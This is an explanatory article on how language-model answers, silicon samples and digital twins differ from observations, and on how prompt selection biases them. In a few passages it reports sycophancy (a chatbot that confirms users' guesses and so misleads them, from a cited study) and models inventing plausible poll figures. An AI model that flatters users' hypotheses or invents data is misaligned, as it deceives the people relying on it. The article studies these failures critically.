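# Treating AI-generated answers as evidence in policy and business decisions

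## What a model's answer is, and how it differs from an observation

A large language model ("model" for short) is a program trained on very large amounts of text that produces an answer by repeatedly drawing a likely next piece of text. Researchers, companies and policy staff now ask models questions that they used to settle by asking people or measuring something, such as what voters think of a proposal, which product customers would buy, or what the research on a treatment found. The answers arrive within seconds, cost very little and are often informative, but they are estimates that depend on what the training text contained and how the user worded the request. When a report presents such an estimate next to survey results, readers may mistake it for an observation.

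### From training text to an answer

Training starts with a huge collection of text, much of it from the internet. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, so that the model gives a high probability to the token that came next in the text. The aim at this stage is to produce a likely continuation of a text. *The Problems of LLM-generated Data in Social Science Research* (Rossi, Harrison and Shklovski, 2024) stresses that these systems were not built to generate faithful data about people.

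Developers then tune the model by training it further on examples of good answers and on people's judgments of which answers are better, so that the preferred kind becomes more probable. Tuning makes a model more useful and less offensive. It can also shift the output away from the mix of views in the original text, which matters to anyone who wants to imitate the public's answers, including the impolite ones. After tuning, the parameters stay fixed until the company releases a new version. The model's knowledge cutoff is the date of the newest training text.

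Last comes the prompt, the instructions and context that a user supplies. For each token *i* that could come next, the model computes a score *z*ᵢ, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

A high setting for the temperature *T* evens out the probabilities, and a setting near zero makes the top-scoring token almost certain. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The machine-learning researcher Ambuj Tewari warns in *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys* (2026) that a different prompt, setting or model version can produce a very different answer.

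A model's random draws can differ greatly from the distribution it is told to follow, although much research on simulated surveys treats each draw like picking a person from a population. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) instructed GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to return A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. All 200 runs returned A. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, 78% of runs returned 42. The model's scores explain these results. On some tasks the leading option scored more than 14 units above the next one, which at *T* = 1 means odds of over a million to one. Getting a 70/30 split from a 14-unit gap would require a temperature of 14 / ln(70/30), or about 17, and OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

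Tuning seems to make the problem worse. Jang and colleagues measured the gap between the requested and the actual distribution as the share of answers that would have to change for the two to match. For OLMo-2, an open model with a published version from each stage of training, the gap grew from 0.24 before tuning to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 after three stages of tuning. Yet when they asked GPT-4o to write out the percentages in a single answer, the average gap was 0.03. These models are small or ageing and newer ones may do better, although five other model families also gave one number disproportionately often when asked for a random one.

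### Synthetic respondents, silicon samples and digital twins

A synthetic respondent is a model told to answer a question as a described person would. A typical prompt might read: "You are a 52-year-old nurse. You rent a flat in the suburbs and drive to work. The city plans a $9 weekday charge on cars entering the centre. Do you support or oppose it? Reply with one word."

To build a silicon sample, a researcher repeats the request with hundreds or thousands of profiles, usually chosen to match the real population in age, income and party loyalty, and counts the replies. Jang and colleagues used 100 profiles, each specifying race, sex, age, education, income and party. They ran some combinations of profile and question 50 times each, and in 57% of those combinations all 50 replies were identical. Most of the variety in a sample like this therefore comes from the differences that the researcher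 wrote into the profiles, and the sample is likely to miss any disagreement about the charge between, for example, two real 52-year-old nurses who both rent in the suburbs.

A digital twin is a synthetic respondent built from detailed data about one real person and meant to answer as that person would. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes one source of such data, Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which over 2,000 people each answered more than 500 questions. A researcher can put one person's answers into the prompt and then ask the model a new question. Researchers can combine twins into any group they like, but they cannot split a profile of a whole group back into individuals. A twin's reply is still the model's output, however much of the prompt came from a real person.

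Silicon sampling goes back to *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2023), which circulated in 2022 before appearing in *Political Analysis*. Argyle and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3 short first-person life stories based on real participants in American surveys, and compared its output with those participants' answers. They argued that the model's bias was fine-grained enough to be useful, since the model would reproduce a particular group's attitudes when given that group's profile. Other researchers had tended to treat bias in a model as one uniform defect.

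Much of the appeal was practical. Fewer people now answer surveys, so pollsters have to contact more of them, and Tewari mentions a provider that charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people. Rossi and colleagues found that most of the papers they reviewed gave scarcity of data as the motive. They remark that people are expensive and complicated to recruit, but not really scarce in the way that scans of a rare disease are.

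### What makes a record an observation

An observation is a record produced by a process that depends on the state of the thing recorded, so that the record would tend to differ if the thing differed. Suppose that support for the $9 charge stood at 55% and fell to 45% last week, after the city published a map of the zone. In a random sample of 1,000 residents the expected number of supporters drops from 550 to 450. Chance alone typically moves that number by about 16, so the survey would almost certainly register the fall. Now take a model whose parameters date from the spring, with no access to news and the same prompts as before. Each possible reply has exactly the probability it had a week earlier. If θ is current support, *M* the trained model, *x* the prompt and *y* the reply, then

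P(*y* | *M*, *x*, θ) = P(*y* | *M*, *x*)

and the size of θ makes no difference. Rossi and colleagues raise the same concern about slower shifts in norms and opinions, which a model's output does not follow.

People with opinions wrote the training text, so the model's answer still carries information about what the public used to think, which is a good guide to the present where opinion changes slowly. Running the prompt 10,000 times adds nothing to that information, because the average converges on the model's own expected answer and any difference between that answer and public opinion remains.

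A survey with a badly skewed sample is still an observation, even though a model's estimate may be closer to the truth. The two differ in what they can reveal, and decision-makers often commission a survey specifically to learn whether something has changed. Conflation means recording, reporting or weighing a synthetic output (anything a model produced without observing the thing described) as if it were an observation. In March 2026, for example, the news site Axios reported what "people" think of their doctors based on a simulation by the company Aaru.

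Answers from very different sources look the same on the page. For example, a user might ask what share of residents support the charge, and the model might return "58%".

If the model found the figure in a poll through a web search, its answer is a report of that poll. The answer then depends on current opinion, because the poll did. It is good evidence of what the poll found once somebody has opened the poll and checked, but the poll itself deserves the citation.

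If the model did not run a search, the figure may be a forecast inferred from patterns in the training text, such as how residents of other cities reacted to similar charges. Such a forecast can be evidence about the charge to the extent that the same model, used in the same way, has done well on comparable questions with known answers.

If the 58% is the share of synthetic respondents who gave a particular reply, it mainly shows how the model connects the described traits with an answer. A researcher can use that to try out a questionnaire or form a hypothesis. It becomes evidence about actual residents only after the researcher compares it with answers or behaviour collected from real people.

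The figure may also be invented, perhaps with a plausible polling firm and sample size attached. An invented figure is evidence only that the model tends to invent things. Rossi and colleagues point out that invented survey replies are especially hard to catch, because they are believable and refer to no fact that anyone could look up. A single paragraph from a model can mix all of these, and its tone doesn't reliably show which is which.

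### Polls, forecasts and weighting

A silicon sample uses training text, profiles and a question to estimate what a poll would find, without collecting new data as a poll does. It is most like an election forecast. The survey firm Verasight, which built several such samples and compared them with its own polls, concludes in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that they are "predictions, not measurements of public opinion". Although Verasight sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in that conclusion, the distinction is sound.

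It is less clear whether polls themselves count as measurements. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, put the question to a graduate seminar in October 2026. In *Frontiers in Making up People* (2026), Recht says a measurement quantifies something that exists, while a forecast predicts a quantity that does not exist yet. The number of ballots cast for a candidate will eventually be a hard fact, but the percentage of likely voters who would choose that candidate today is much vaguer. Recht sees nothing wrong with using models to predict the ballots, with or without interviews, and considers language models excellent at prediction. Opinion is a harder case because no later count can show which estimate was right. Recht asks which one to trust when a silicon sample and an online panel disagree.

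Recht also supplies the best argument against drawing a sharp line, in *Polls Without People* (2026). The textbook margin of error assumes a truly random sample, and pollsters never get one, since many people cannot be reached or refuse to answer. So they repair the sample with a model. In post-stratification they divide the population into groups by age, education and so on, and compute

estimate = Σ *w*₉ × *ȳ*₉

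where *w*₉ is the share of group *g* in the population and *ȳ*₉ is the average answer of the people from that group who responded. (The subscript stands for the group.) This works if respondents and non-respondents within a group think alike, which is an assumption. Some groups will have no respondents at all, and then a statistical model has to fill the gap. The choice of model can shift a result by far more than the published margin of error. Another technique, calibration, starts from a model's prediction for the whole population and corrects it by the average error among the people interviewed. Anyone who fully trusted the prediction, Recht notes, could throw the correction away. As response rates fall, in this view, surveys come to reflect what experts believe about society more than what society is.

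That is a fair description of where polling is heading, but a poll still differs from a silicon sample because its terms *ȳ*₉ come from people. Poorly chosen weights put the estimate at the wrong level, but if support among respondents drops by ten points in every group, the estimate still drops by ten points, because the weights add up to one. A silicon sample replaces *ȳ*₉ with the model's fixed probabilities, so its estimate stays the same when opinion changes. The difference is one of degree, though, and it shrinks as models fill in more of the groups, so a poll that relies on a handful of interviews and an elaborate model is close to being a forecast.

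Courtney Kennedy, who heads survey methods at Pew Research Center, also makes an argument about democracy that better AI accuracy would not answer. In Pew's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?*, she allows that AI may come to imitate people's answers more accurately, but says Pew would go on interviewing only real people because polls are there to give the public a voice.

### Leakage

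How far to trust a model's estimate depends on how accurate its past estimates were, but leakage can make that record misleading. Leakage occurs when a model's training text contains the results it is later tested on. A close match between estimate and result may then show only that the model has stored a published finding, which is little evidence of how it would do on a question nobody has studied.

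A model asked to simulate a famous experiment may simply reproduce results described in its training text. Rossi and colleagues discuss a simulation of Stanley Milgram's 1963 obedience study, in which participants followed orders to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks. Because so many texts describe the study, the researchers who ran the simulation altered the details, and still got a level of compliance similar to Milgram's. Rossi and colleagues suspect that the match reflects a common Western belief about how people behave in that experiment. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* raises a related concern about early tests of digital twins, which relied on a narrow set of well-known experiments and surveys. Outsiders usually cannot check whether a model's training text included a particular study, since most companies keep that text secret.

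A cleaner defence is to ask about something that happened after the model's knowledge cutoff. GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it did not include the 2020 presidential vote that Argyle and colleagues studied. Verasight did the same with a June 2025 poll of 1,500 American adults, which included a question on an issue more recent than the model's cutoff. The protection does not last, because the next version of the model may have the published results in its training text, and a model with web search can find them immediately.

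### Anonymised records and survey bots

Statistical agencies have long used a similar name, "synthetic data", for artificial records they publish to protect confidentiality. They fit a model designed for the purpose to real records, such as a census, and use it to generate records that keep the important patterns of the originals without exposing anyone. The agency still holds the originals and can measure how well the artificial records match them. A language model's output has no such original to be compared with, so Rossi and colleagues ask how anyone can judge its fidelity.

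Using bots to fill in surveys meant for people is fraud, and it mostly affects opt-in surveys, which anyone can join for a small reward. Kennedy estimates that somebody with five bot accounts could in theory earn $30,000 a month from such surveys, compared with $22 from Pew Research Center's panel, whose members Pew selects at random from home addresses. When Pew checked written answers for signs of bots, its reviewers marked as "probable AI" those that contained phrases like "As an AI" or were too stiffly formal for a person to have written. In these cases the pollster meant to survey people and was deceived, whereas whoever commissions a silicon sample knows that no one was asked. That knowledge gets lost later, when the number is passed to somebody else.

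## How the user's expectations enter the data

The person who writes the prompt usually also decides whether to keep the answer. A city planner who wants to know how residents feel about the $9 charge might try one prompt, find the result odd, add a sentence about traffic and run it again. In *Foundation Priors* (2025), Sanjog Misra of the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business models this habit mathematically. Misra concludes that the output amounts to a statement of belief shaped by both the user and the AI model, and the argument does not depend on the AI model being bad.

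### Prompting until the answer looks right

Misra's user wants to learn about an unknown quantity θ, here the share of residents who support the charge. Before asking, the user holds a prior, a probability distribution π(θ) that gives more weight to the values the user finds more believable. (The posterior is the updated distribution, after the user has taken data into account.) The user also has a likelihood, *L*(*D* | θ), which is the probability of seeing the data *D* if θ were the true value. Together these imply what the data ought to look like, which Misra calls the anticipated data:

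π(*D*ₐ) = ∫ *L*(*D*ₐ | θ) π(θ) dθ

The user works out what the answers would look like at each possible level of support, then averages over the levels, weighting each by how believable it is. A user with a vague prior expects almost anything, and a firmer prior narrows that range. In Misra's example, a user asks for data on ice-cream sales in Chicago and expects sales to be higher in summer than in winter. Output with a peak in January would look wrong to this user before any comparison with real sales.

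The user then sends a prompt *q*, receives synthetic data *D*ₛ(*q*) and compares the two. Misra represents the comparison by a divergence,

κ(π(*D*ₐ) ‖ *D*ₛ(*q*)),

a number that is small when the synthetic data resemble the anticipated data and large when they don't. The form of κ is left to the user, who might compare averages or compute something more elaborate. In practice it may be no more than a feeling that a figure looks off. If the planner expects 70% support and the model returns 45%, the 25-point gap can serve as κ.

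Next the user rewrites the prompt to shrink the gap. Misra writes this step as

*q*ₜ₊₁ = *q*ₜ − η ∇κ

where *t* counts the attempts, ∇κ is the direction in which κ rises fastest and η sets how large a change the user makes. The formula comes from gradient descent, the standard method for training models. Real users do not compute gradients of their own sentences, of course, and Misra offers the equation as an abstraction for any procedure that keeps output according to how closely it resembles what the user anticipated.

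A user may stop when κ falls below some tolerance τ, at which point the data look as expected. Another may stop when rewriting no longer changes κ by more than a small amount ε, and a third may have time for only a set number of attempts. The stopping rule affects how much the user's expectations shape the data. Misra reads a low limit on attempts as a sign that the user relies less on the prior and will accept a broader range of output.

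The user remains part of the process even when the model is fine-tuned on the user's own data. In Misra's account, the extra data change both the model and the user's expectations, and the user then rewrites prompts with that changed model and those changed expectations.

### Selection and circularity

Suppose the planner who expects 70% tries four reasonable prompts in turn, gets support of 45%, 52%, 61% and 69%, then stops and reports 69%. The result is real, but the planner chose it because it matched the expectation. A colleague who expected 45% would have stopped after the first prompt and reported that result. The four results average 57% and span 24 points. That spread shows how much the answer depends on the prompt's wording, and the report omits it when the planner discards the first three results.

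This is selection, and Misra argues that it leads to epistemic circularity: the user wants to learn about θ from the data, but a belief about θ helped to choose the data. A little algebra shows the extreme case. Suppose the rewriting succeeds so completely that the synthetic data behave like random draws from the anticipated data. If the user then updates on them as though they were real, the average posterior is

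∫ π(θ | *D*) π(*D*) d*D* = π(θ)

which is the prior again. On average the user has learned nothing, as one would hope, since no information about residents has come in.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, prove the same result for a chatbot whose examples always fit the hypothesis the user has just stated. In their setup, each user picks a hypothesis with a probability equal to its believability, states it, and receives evidence generated as if it were true. The users reason perfectly but mistake this evidence for an independent sample of the world. Averaged over all users, beliefs do not change. But each user grows steadily more confident in the hypothesis they stated, so a population can end up full of people who are certain of different hypotheses.

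An experiment tested the idea on 557 online participants, who had to discover a rule about sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, and a tempting wrong guess is that they go up by two. Among participants who saw random sets of even numbers, 29.5% found the rule. Among those who used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with no special instructions about which sets to show, 5.9% did. That is close to the 8.4% for a version instructed to confirm each guess, and the two versions raised confidence by similar amounts. A number puzzle differs greatly from a simulated survey, and here the chatbot did the selecting, whereas in Misra's account the user does, though both could happen at once.

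In practice, prompting is usually not fully circular, because the training text limits what a prompt can produce. If a planner expects 70% support for the charge but ten rewrites of the prompt all give about 45%, the expectation conflicts with patterns in that text. Such a persistent mismatch is probably the most informative result a user can get from the exercise. How closely the data reflect the user's expectations therefore depends on how easily the answer changes with the wording, which varies by question.

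Misra does not dispute that the output is informative, but informative output can hide the user's contribution. The planner's 69% sample may also show that drivers oppose the charge more than cyclists do, a pattern the model could have learned from text about other cities. A reader who checks such details finds them sensible and comes to trust the 69% as well, even though the planner steered that figure. Misra conjectures that users, and researchers more broadly, may not think of prompting as adding anything subjective.

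### Deriving the foundation prior

Misra next asks what somebody should believe about θ after seeing synthetic data of this kind. The answer is a new distribution ρ(θ) that has to meet two requirements. It should stay close to the user's prior, and Misra measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(ρ ‖ π) = ∫ ρ(θ) log[ρ(θ) / π(θ)] dθ

which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as ρ puts weight on values that π considered unlikely. It should also fit the synthetic data well enough, meaning that the average log-likelihood under ρ reaches some threshold *C*:

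∫ ρ(θ) log *L*(*D*ₛ | θ) dθ ≥ *C*

To find the closest ρ that meets the threshold, Misra attaches a multiplier λ ≥ 0 to the second requirement and minimises

∫ ρ(θ) log[ρ(θ) / π(θ)] dθ − λ [∫ ρ(θ) log *L*(*D*ₛ | θ) dθ − *C*]

At the minimum, a small change in ρ at any value of θ makes no difference to this expression. That condition gives

log ρ(θ) = log π(θ) + λ log *L*(*D*ₛ | θ) + constant

and taking exponentials gives

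ρ(θ) ∝ π(θ) × *L*(*D*ₛ | θ)^λ

where ∝ means "proportional to" and the constant makes the probabilities add up to one. This is Bayes' rule, the ordinary formula for updating beliefs on data, except that it raises the likelihood of the synthetic data to the power λ. Misra calls ρ the foundation prior, after "foundation model", a broad term that includes large language models. It counts as a prior, although data have already gone into it, because the user has yet to bring in any observations.

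Misra interprets λ as the user's trust in the synthetic data. At λ = 0, the likelihood term equals one everywhere, so the user ignores the output and keeps the prior. At λ = 1, the user applies Bayes' rule in full and treats each synthetic answer as if a person had given it. At λ = 0.05, 20 synthetic answers count as much as one human answer.

The log-likelihood of independent answers is a sum with one term per answer, so the influence of the synthetic data grows with λ times the number of answers, *N*ₛ. At λ = 0.05, 1,000 answers weigh as much as 50 people, and 10,000 weigh as much as 500. Readers therefore need both λ and *N*ₛ to know how strong the prior is.

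In the derivation, the threshold *C* determines λ. A stricter demand for fit produces a larger λ, which can exceed 1. In use, however, Misra treats λ as a number the user picks to express trust, and considers values of 1 or more troubling because they would let output that is free to generate outweigh any real data. The derivation therefore supports the form of the equation but doesn't supply a value for λ. Setting that value by comparison with human data, or averaging over the prompts that different people would write, is a separate statistical problem.

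### A worked example

Suppose the planner's prior for the share of supporters is Beta(2, 2). A Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution has mean *a* / (*a* + *b*) and acts like *a* earlier yes answers and *b* earlier no answers. Statisticians have long expressed beliefs as the results of an imaginary earlier experiment, and *Synthetic Priors* (2026) notes that the physicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys did so in 1961. The planner's beliefs are equivalent to only four imaginary answers, two yes and two no, so support of 20% or 80% would not be very surprising.

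The model then produces 1,000 synthetic answers, 700 of them yes. The city also interviews 50 randomly chosen residents, and 20 say yes. To combine everything, the planner adds up the yes and no answers, with each synthetic answer counting as λ of a person:

posterior = Beta(2 + 700λ + 20, 2 + 300λ + 30)

posterior mean = (22 + 700λ) / (54 + 1,000λ)

| λ | The 1,000 synthetic answers count as | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
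|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 people | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 10 people | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 50 people | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1,000 people | 0.69 | 0.01 |

At λ = 0.05 the synthetic answers and the interviews count equally, so the estimate is 55%, halfway between the interviews' 40% and the synthetic answers' 70%. Even this low level of trust reverses the conclusion, lowering the probability that fewer than half of residents support the charge from 92% at λ = 0 to 16%. At λ = 1 the interviews have almost no effect on the estimate. If the planner keeps λ at 0.05 but generates 10,000 answers with the same 70% split, the estimate rises from 55% to 67% without any new interviews.

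The formula also has a weakness when, as in the example, the user rewrote the prompt to match the prior. Misra takes the synthetic data as given, arguing that the prior's influence on them is "already encoded" and needs no further treatment. That seems unjustified here, because the formula multiplies π(θ) by the likelihood of data that the user selected for agreeing with π(θ), which counts the same belief twice.

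A planner with the firmer prior Beta(14, 6), which has a mean of 70% and is worth 20 imaginary answers, might adjust the prompt until 700 of 1,000 synthetic answers are yes and then apply λ = 0.05. The result is Beta(49, 21), which still has a mean of 70%, but the standard deviation has fallen from 10 percentage points to about 5, possibly on no evidence beyond the planner's own expectation. The 50 interviews would then lower the planner's estimate only to 57.5%, compared with 49% if the synthetic data had not been used. Some of the 700 answers may reflect real patterns in the training text, but the formula cannot separate those patterns from the planner's expectation. A lower λ reduces the double counting but does not remove it.

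### Free answers and the standard error

The usual standard error for a share *p* among *N* independent answers is √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*). For the planner's 1,000 synthetic answers, this is about 1.4 percentage points, and for 100,000 it would be 0.14. Generating more answers costs almost nothing, so the user can make the standard error as small as they like. Misra concludes that standard errors for such data are meaningless. If they had their usual meaning, enough synthetic answers would settle any question about the public perfectly, and nobody would need real data again.

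"Meaningless" is a little strong, because the figure is accurate for the model's own long-run average, though not for residents' opinions. Hou and Wang (2026), in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, separate the random error from the model's bias. If θ is the true share, μ the model's long-run average, σ² the variance of a single synthetic answer and *M* the number of independent answers, then the expected squared error of the synthetic average is

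σ² / *M* + (μ − θ)²

Collecting more synthetic answers reduces sampling error but not the model's bias. Hou and Wang calculate the effect on a standard 95% confidence interval when true support is 45% and the model's average is 50%. The interval contains the true value 81.4% of the time with 100 synthetic answers but only 10.9% of the time with 1,000, because it gets narrower while still centering on about 50%.

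Human surveys have bias too, and a very large poll with a skewed sample can have almost no sampling error and still be wrong. But every extra interview costs money, so pollsters can rarely collect enough responses to make sampling error negligible. Anyone can collect that many answers from a model in an afternoon, which leaves the bias unchanged.

### How different is this from designing a survey?

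Misra acknowledges that people who run surveys and experiments also make subjective choices when they word questions, draw samples and specify statistical models. Prompting differs, Misra argues, because users reject answers and revise the prompt until they get one they like. A pollster who disliked a result of 45% and kept fielding new versions of the questionnaire until one produced 70% would be doing something close to p-hacking, which means trying one analysis after another until a result passes the test for statistical significance. Misra concedes that honest researchers do something a bit similar when they run pilot studies to see whether a design delivers usable data, but their colleagues know about pilots and accept them.

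*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) warns that researchers can easily "prompt hack" a simulated experiment by trying many prompts and reporting only the favourable results. *Prompt-Hacking* (2025) coins the term PARKing, for "Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes", and suggests that researchers may do it unknowingly.

The reply is convincing for users who rewrite and discard, but it does not cover everyone who uses a prompt. If the city writes one prompt, records it publicly and runs it once, it discards nothing, and the process no longer resembles p-hacking. Whoever writes the prompt then has about as much influence as someone who writes a questionnaire, although the synthetic answers are still not observations.

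Even a single prompt may contain some of the user's expectations. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, asked 768 people what they believed about six topics, such as nuclear energy and the health effects of caffeine, and had them write a search query on each. An assistant who did not know the hypothesis rated which way each query leaned. The lean correlated with the writer's beliefs on every topic, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.24. Another 713 people each chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Their correlation was 0.34, though only 8% said they had written the query to confirm what they believed. Even the highest of these modest correlations accounts for only about 12% of the variation between queries, and on most topics fewer than a quarter of the queries leaned either way.

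A question's slant carries through to the answer. When Leung and Urminsky showed 774 people ChatGPT's reply to one of two queries slanted in opposite directions, the two groups' beliefs afterwards differed by about half a standard deviation on gas prices, crime rates and nuclear energy, even though the replies explicitly acknowledged the opposing view. So even a prompt that is never revised reflects its author's expectations to some degree, though probably much less than a prompt revised ten times.

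A city might ask synthetic residents about a $9 congestion charge in one run and a $15 charge in another, keeping the rest of the prompt the same. The model's output for $15 might still reflect an assumption that the city is bigger and more congested, so the comparison would mix the effect of the price with the effect of the imagined city. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023) recommends describing the experimental design in the prompt, including which feature varies at random and the range of values it can take.

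It is also hard to prove that a researcher fixed a prompt in advance. Preregistration, in which researchers file their plan before collecting data, works for human studies because the data do not exist yet. A released model is available at any time, so a researcher can try 50 prompts and then preregister the best one. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose a way round this in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*. Researchers file the prompt, the settings and a list of eligible model families, then run the analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards.

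Thomas and colleagues tested whether setups that give a false result on one model also give one on the next, using two tasks with known answers. In one, models looked for AI-written texts among peer reviews from 2020, which predate public chatbots, so the correct share was zero. In the other, models judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, and the correct share for the second day was about half. Across 20 models and 11 ways of setting up the analysis, most setups that gave a false result on one model did not do so on the next (73.9% in the first task and 72.7% in the second). The researchers also followed their own procedure. Of seven setups that had produced a false result on the previous model, six did not produce one on the first eligible model released after the researchers filed their plan.

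The threshold for a false result was low, at three percentage points from the truth. In the diary task, with 100 pairs of days, a standard test would have required nine points. About a quarter of the false results also went undetected, presumably because new models share some of the old models' tendencies. Both tasks involved labelling real text rather than simulating people. Even so, the finding supports Misra's picture in one respect, because a result that depends on a particular match between prompt and model is weak evidence about the world.

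Misra gives less attention to one advantage that model experiments have over polls, which is that they are easier to repeat. If a pollster quietly discarded three surveys, outsiders can't field them again under the same conditions. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* points out that anyone with the code can often repeat a model experiment for a few dollars, and can also change the wording, the temperature or the language to see whether the result survives. Published code doesn't show which prompts the researcher discarded, but a sceptic can use it to check quickly whether similar prompts give a different answer.

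Finally, Misra's account of prompting is, as Misra says, a stylised model, and it includes no data on how people actually prompt. The nearest test is *Prompting in the Dark* (He, Naphade and Huang, 2025), which examined whether people get closer to what they want as they revise their prompts. Twenty participants wrote prompts telling a model to rate the sentiment of tweets on a five-point scale, then revised them after seeing the results. At the end they labelled tweets by hand, and the researchers compared the model's labels with theirs. After four or more rounds, the model's labels had moved closer to the participant's own for only nine of the 20.

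That counts against the idea in Misra's equation that each revision lowers κ. It counts less against the claim about selection, because matching someone's judgment tweet by tweet is much harder than producing the one familiar percentage a planner hopes to see. People may also stop revising because they are satisfied, even if the output is no closer to what they wanted. On balance, users' expectations seem to influence which output they keep, but experiments are needed to measure how strong that influence is in everyday work.

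### A prior without an analyst

O'Hagan and Ročková (2025), in *AI-Powered Bayesian Inference*, agree that model output belongs in the prior, but they leave the person writing the prompt out of the mathematics. Their unknown is the whole distribution *F* from which real cases come, and they give it the prior

*F* ~ DP(α, *F*ᴀɪ)

DP stands for Dirichlet process, a probability distribution whose draws are themselves distributions. It centres on *F*ᴀɪ, the distribution of the model's output, and a larger α keeps the draws closer to that centre. After *n* real cases, the posterior centres on the mixture

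α / (α + *n*) × *F*ᴀɪ + *n* / (α + *n*) × (distribution of the real cases)

so α is the number of real cases that the output is worth. If α = 50 and the model puts support at 70%, then 50 interviews with 20 yes answers give an estimate of 0.55, as Misra's formula did at λ = 0.05.

The two methods differ when the user generates more output. O'Hagan and Ročková divide α among the synthetic cases, so generating more of them does not strengthen the prior. In Misra's formula, more synthetic cases do strengthen the prior unless the user lowers λ to compensate or, as Misra also mentions, caps the effective sample size. If α stays fixed while real cases accumulate, the real cases eventually outweigh the synthetic ones, whatever the model produced.

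One of their tests used 366 records of patients with six easily confused skin diseases. They put each patient's symptom scores, age and family history into a standard prompt and asked GPT-4o how probable each disease was. On its own, GPT-4o's top choice was right about 60% of the time. They then trained a small neural network on 58 patients with known diagnoses, plus GPT-4o's synthetic diagnoses for others. The network did best when all the synthetic diagnoses together counted as a single patient (α = 1), which made it about 5% more accurate than without them. When the synthetic diagnoses counted as more than 10 patients (α > 10), the network did worse than without them.

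Misra groups this paper with work that treats a model as an objective prior, one that does not change with the analyst. This is a fair description of the mathematics, since nothing in *F*ᴀɪ depends on what the researcher hoped to see. But O'Hagan and Ročková call their prior subjective, and they describe choosing α as a search for the right degree of subjectivity.

Which treatment is better seems to depend on the task. In the skin-disease test, an analyst's hopes could have little influence on the data because real patients supplied nearly all the content of the prompts, the same template was used for everyone, and known diagnoses showed how much weight the output deserved. Misra's version is closer to the truth when a planner invents profiles, words a new question and has no human answers to compare with. Treating the output as fixed also doesn't make it accurate. *Supercharging Bayesian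 Inference with Reliable AI-Informed Priors* (2026), a follow-up paper, acknowledges that users of the method "hope" that the model's samples resemble real ones.

### When a firm's beliefs come back as research

Misra wants people to use synthetic output wherever they would otherwise guess. Researchers planning an experiment, for example, must assume an effect size to decide how many participants to recruit, and a model's assumption may well be better than theirs. Misra also cites a study in which models' judgments of which car brands resemble each other matched people's more than 75% of the time. A company could use such judgments to predict which cars buyers would switch between.

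Misra prefers designs in which real data can correct the model's output. In one, a company prompts a model to simulate many kinds of customer, from bargain hunters to brand loyalists, and uses the simulated choices to estimate how each kind responds to price and quality. It then uses actual market shares to estimate how common each kind is. The prompting can be as subjective as the company likes, because a kind of customer that exists only in its imagination should get a weight near zero.

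Many companies would rather skip the second step. Misra mentions a vendor of synthetic respondents with the slogan "User Research. Without the users." Suppose a product team is sure customers want a new feature. The team writes the profiles and the questions, discards the runs in which the simulated customers seem unrealistically negative, and shows the board that 80% approve. The board never saw the discarded runs and takes the figure for market research. Misra warns that firms that treat simulated customers as measurements risk making decisions that "primarily reflect internal beliefs rather than external evidence".

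## Tests against opinion surveys and elections

How much a company loses by leaving out users depends on how closely simulated answers match real ones. Researchers test this by asking people and synthetic respondents the same questions. The simulated answers have come close on subjects that pollsters ask about constantly, such as approval of the American president, but have been much less accurate on newer or less familiar subjects and on the views of particular groups.

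Pew Research Center published its test of digital twins in September 2026. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), Smith and five colleagues conclude that the twins estimated the public mood poorly and made especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. In the chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, they add that the synthetic respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. The second error could easily mislead a planner into expecting, for example, no opposition from a group because almost all of its synthetic members support a proposal, when only 62% of its real members do.

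According to Pew Research Center, earlier studies have found that AI-generated estimates stereotype groups, represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones and understate how much people disagree.

The most detailed series of tests comes from Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and would lose business if simulations replaced them. But it publishes its methods and reports the questions on which the simulations did well.

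### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Verasight began its tests in 2025 with 1,500 people who had answered one of its polls. For each person, it wrote a paragraph listing their traits and party, then had a model predict their answers. Of the five OpenAI models it tried, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap one, did best. Two of the questions were standard in American polling: whether people approve of President Trump, and which party's candidate they would back for Congress (the "generic ballot"). Errors on these two ranged from 4 to 23 percentage points depending on the model, according to the summary quoted in FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025). Even the best model overstated disapproval of Trump, and it almost never answered "don't know", although about 3% of people did.

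A third question, which few pollsters had asked before, was whether to limit local zoning rules so that builders could put up more homes. The model put the wrong side in the lead, exaggerated support for both sides and again produced almost no "don't knows". A city relying on the simulation would have been wrong about what most people wanted.

Verasight's later studies covered more subjects and scored them by mean absolute error. For a question with *K* possible answers, this is

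(1 / *K*) Σₖ |*s*ₖ − *h*ₖ|

where *s*ₖ is the percentage of synthetic respondents who gave answer *k* and *h*ₖ is the percentage of people who did. If people split 50/40/10 between yes, no and don't know, and the model returns 60/38/2, the errors are 10, 2 and 8 points, and the mean is 6.7.

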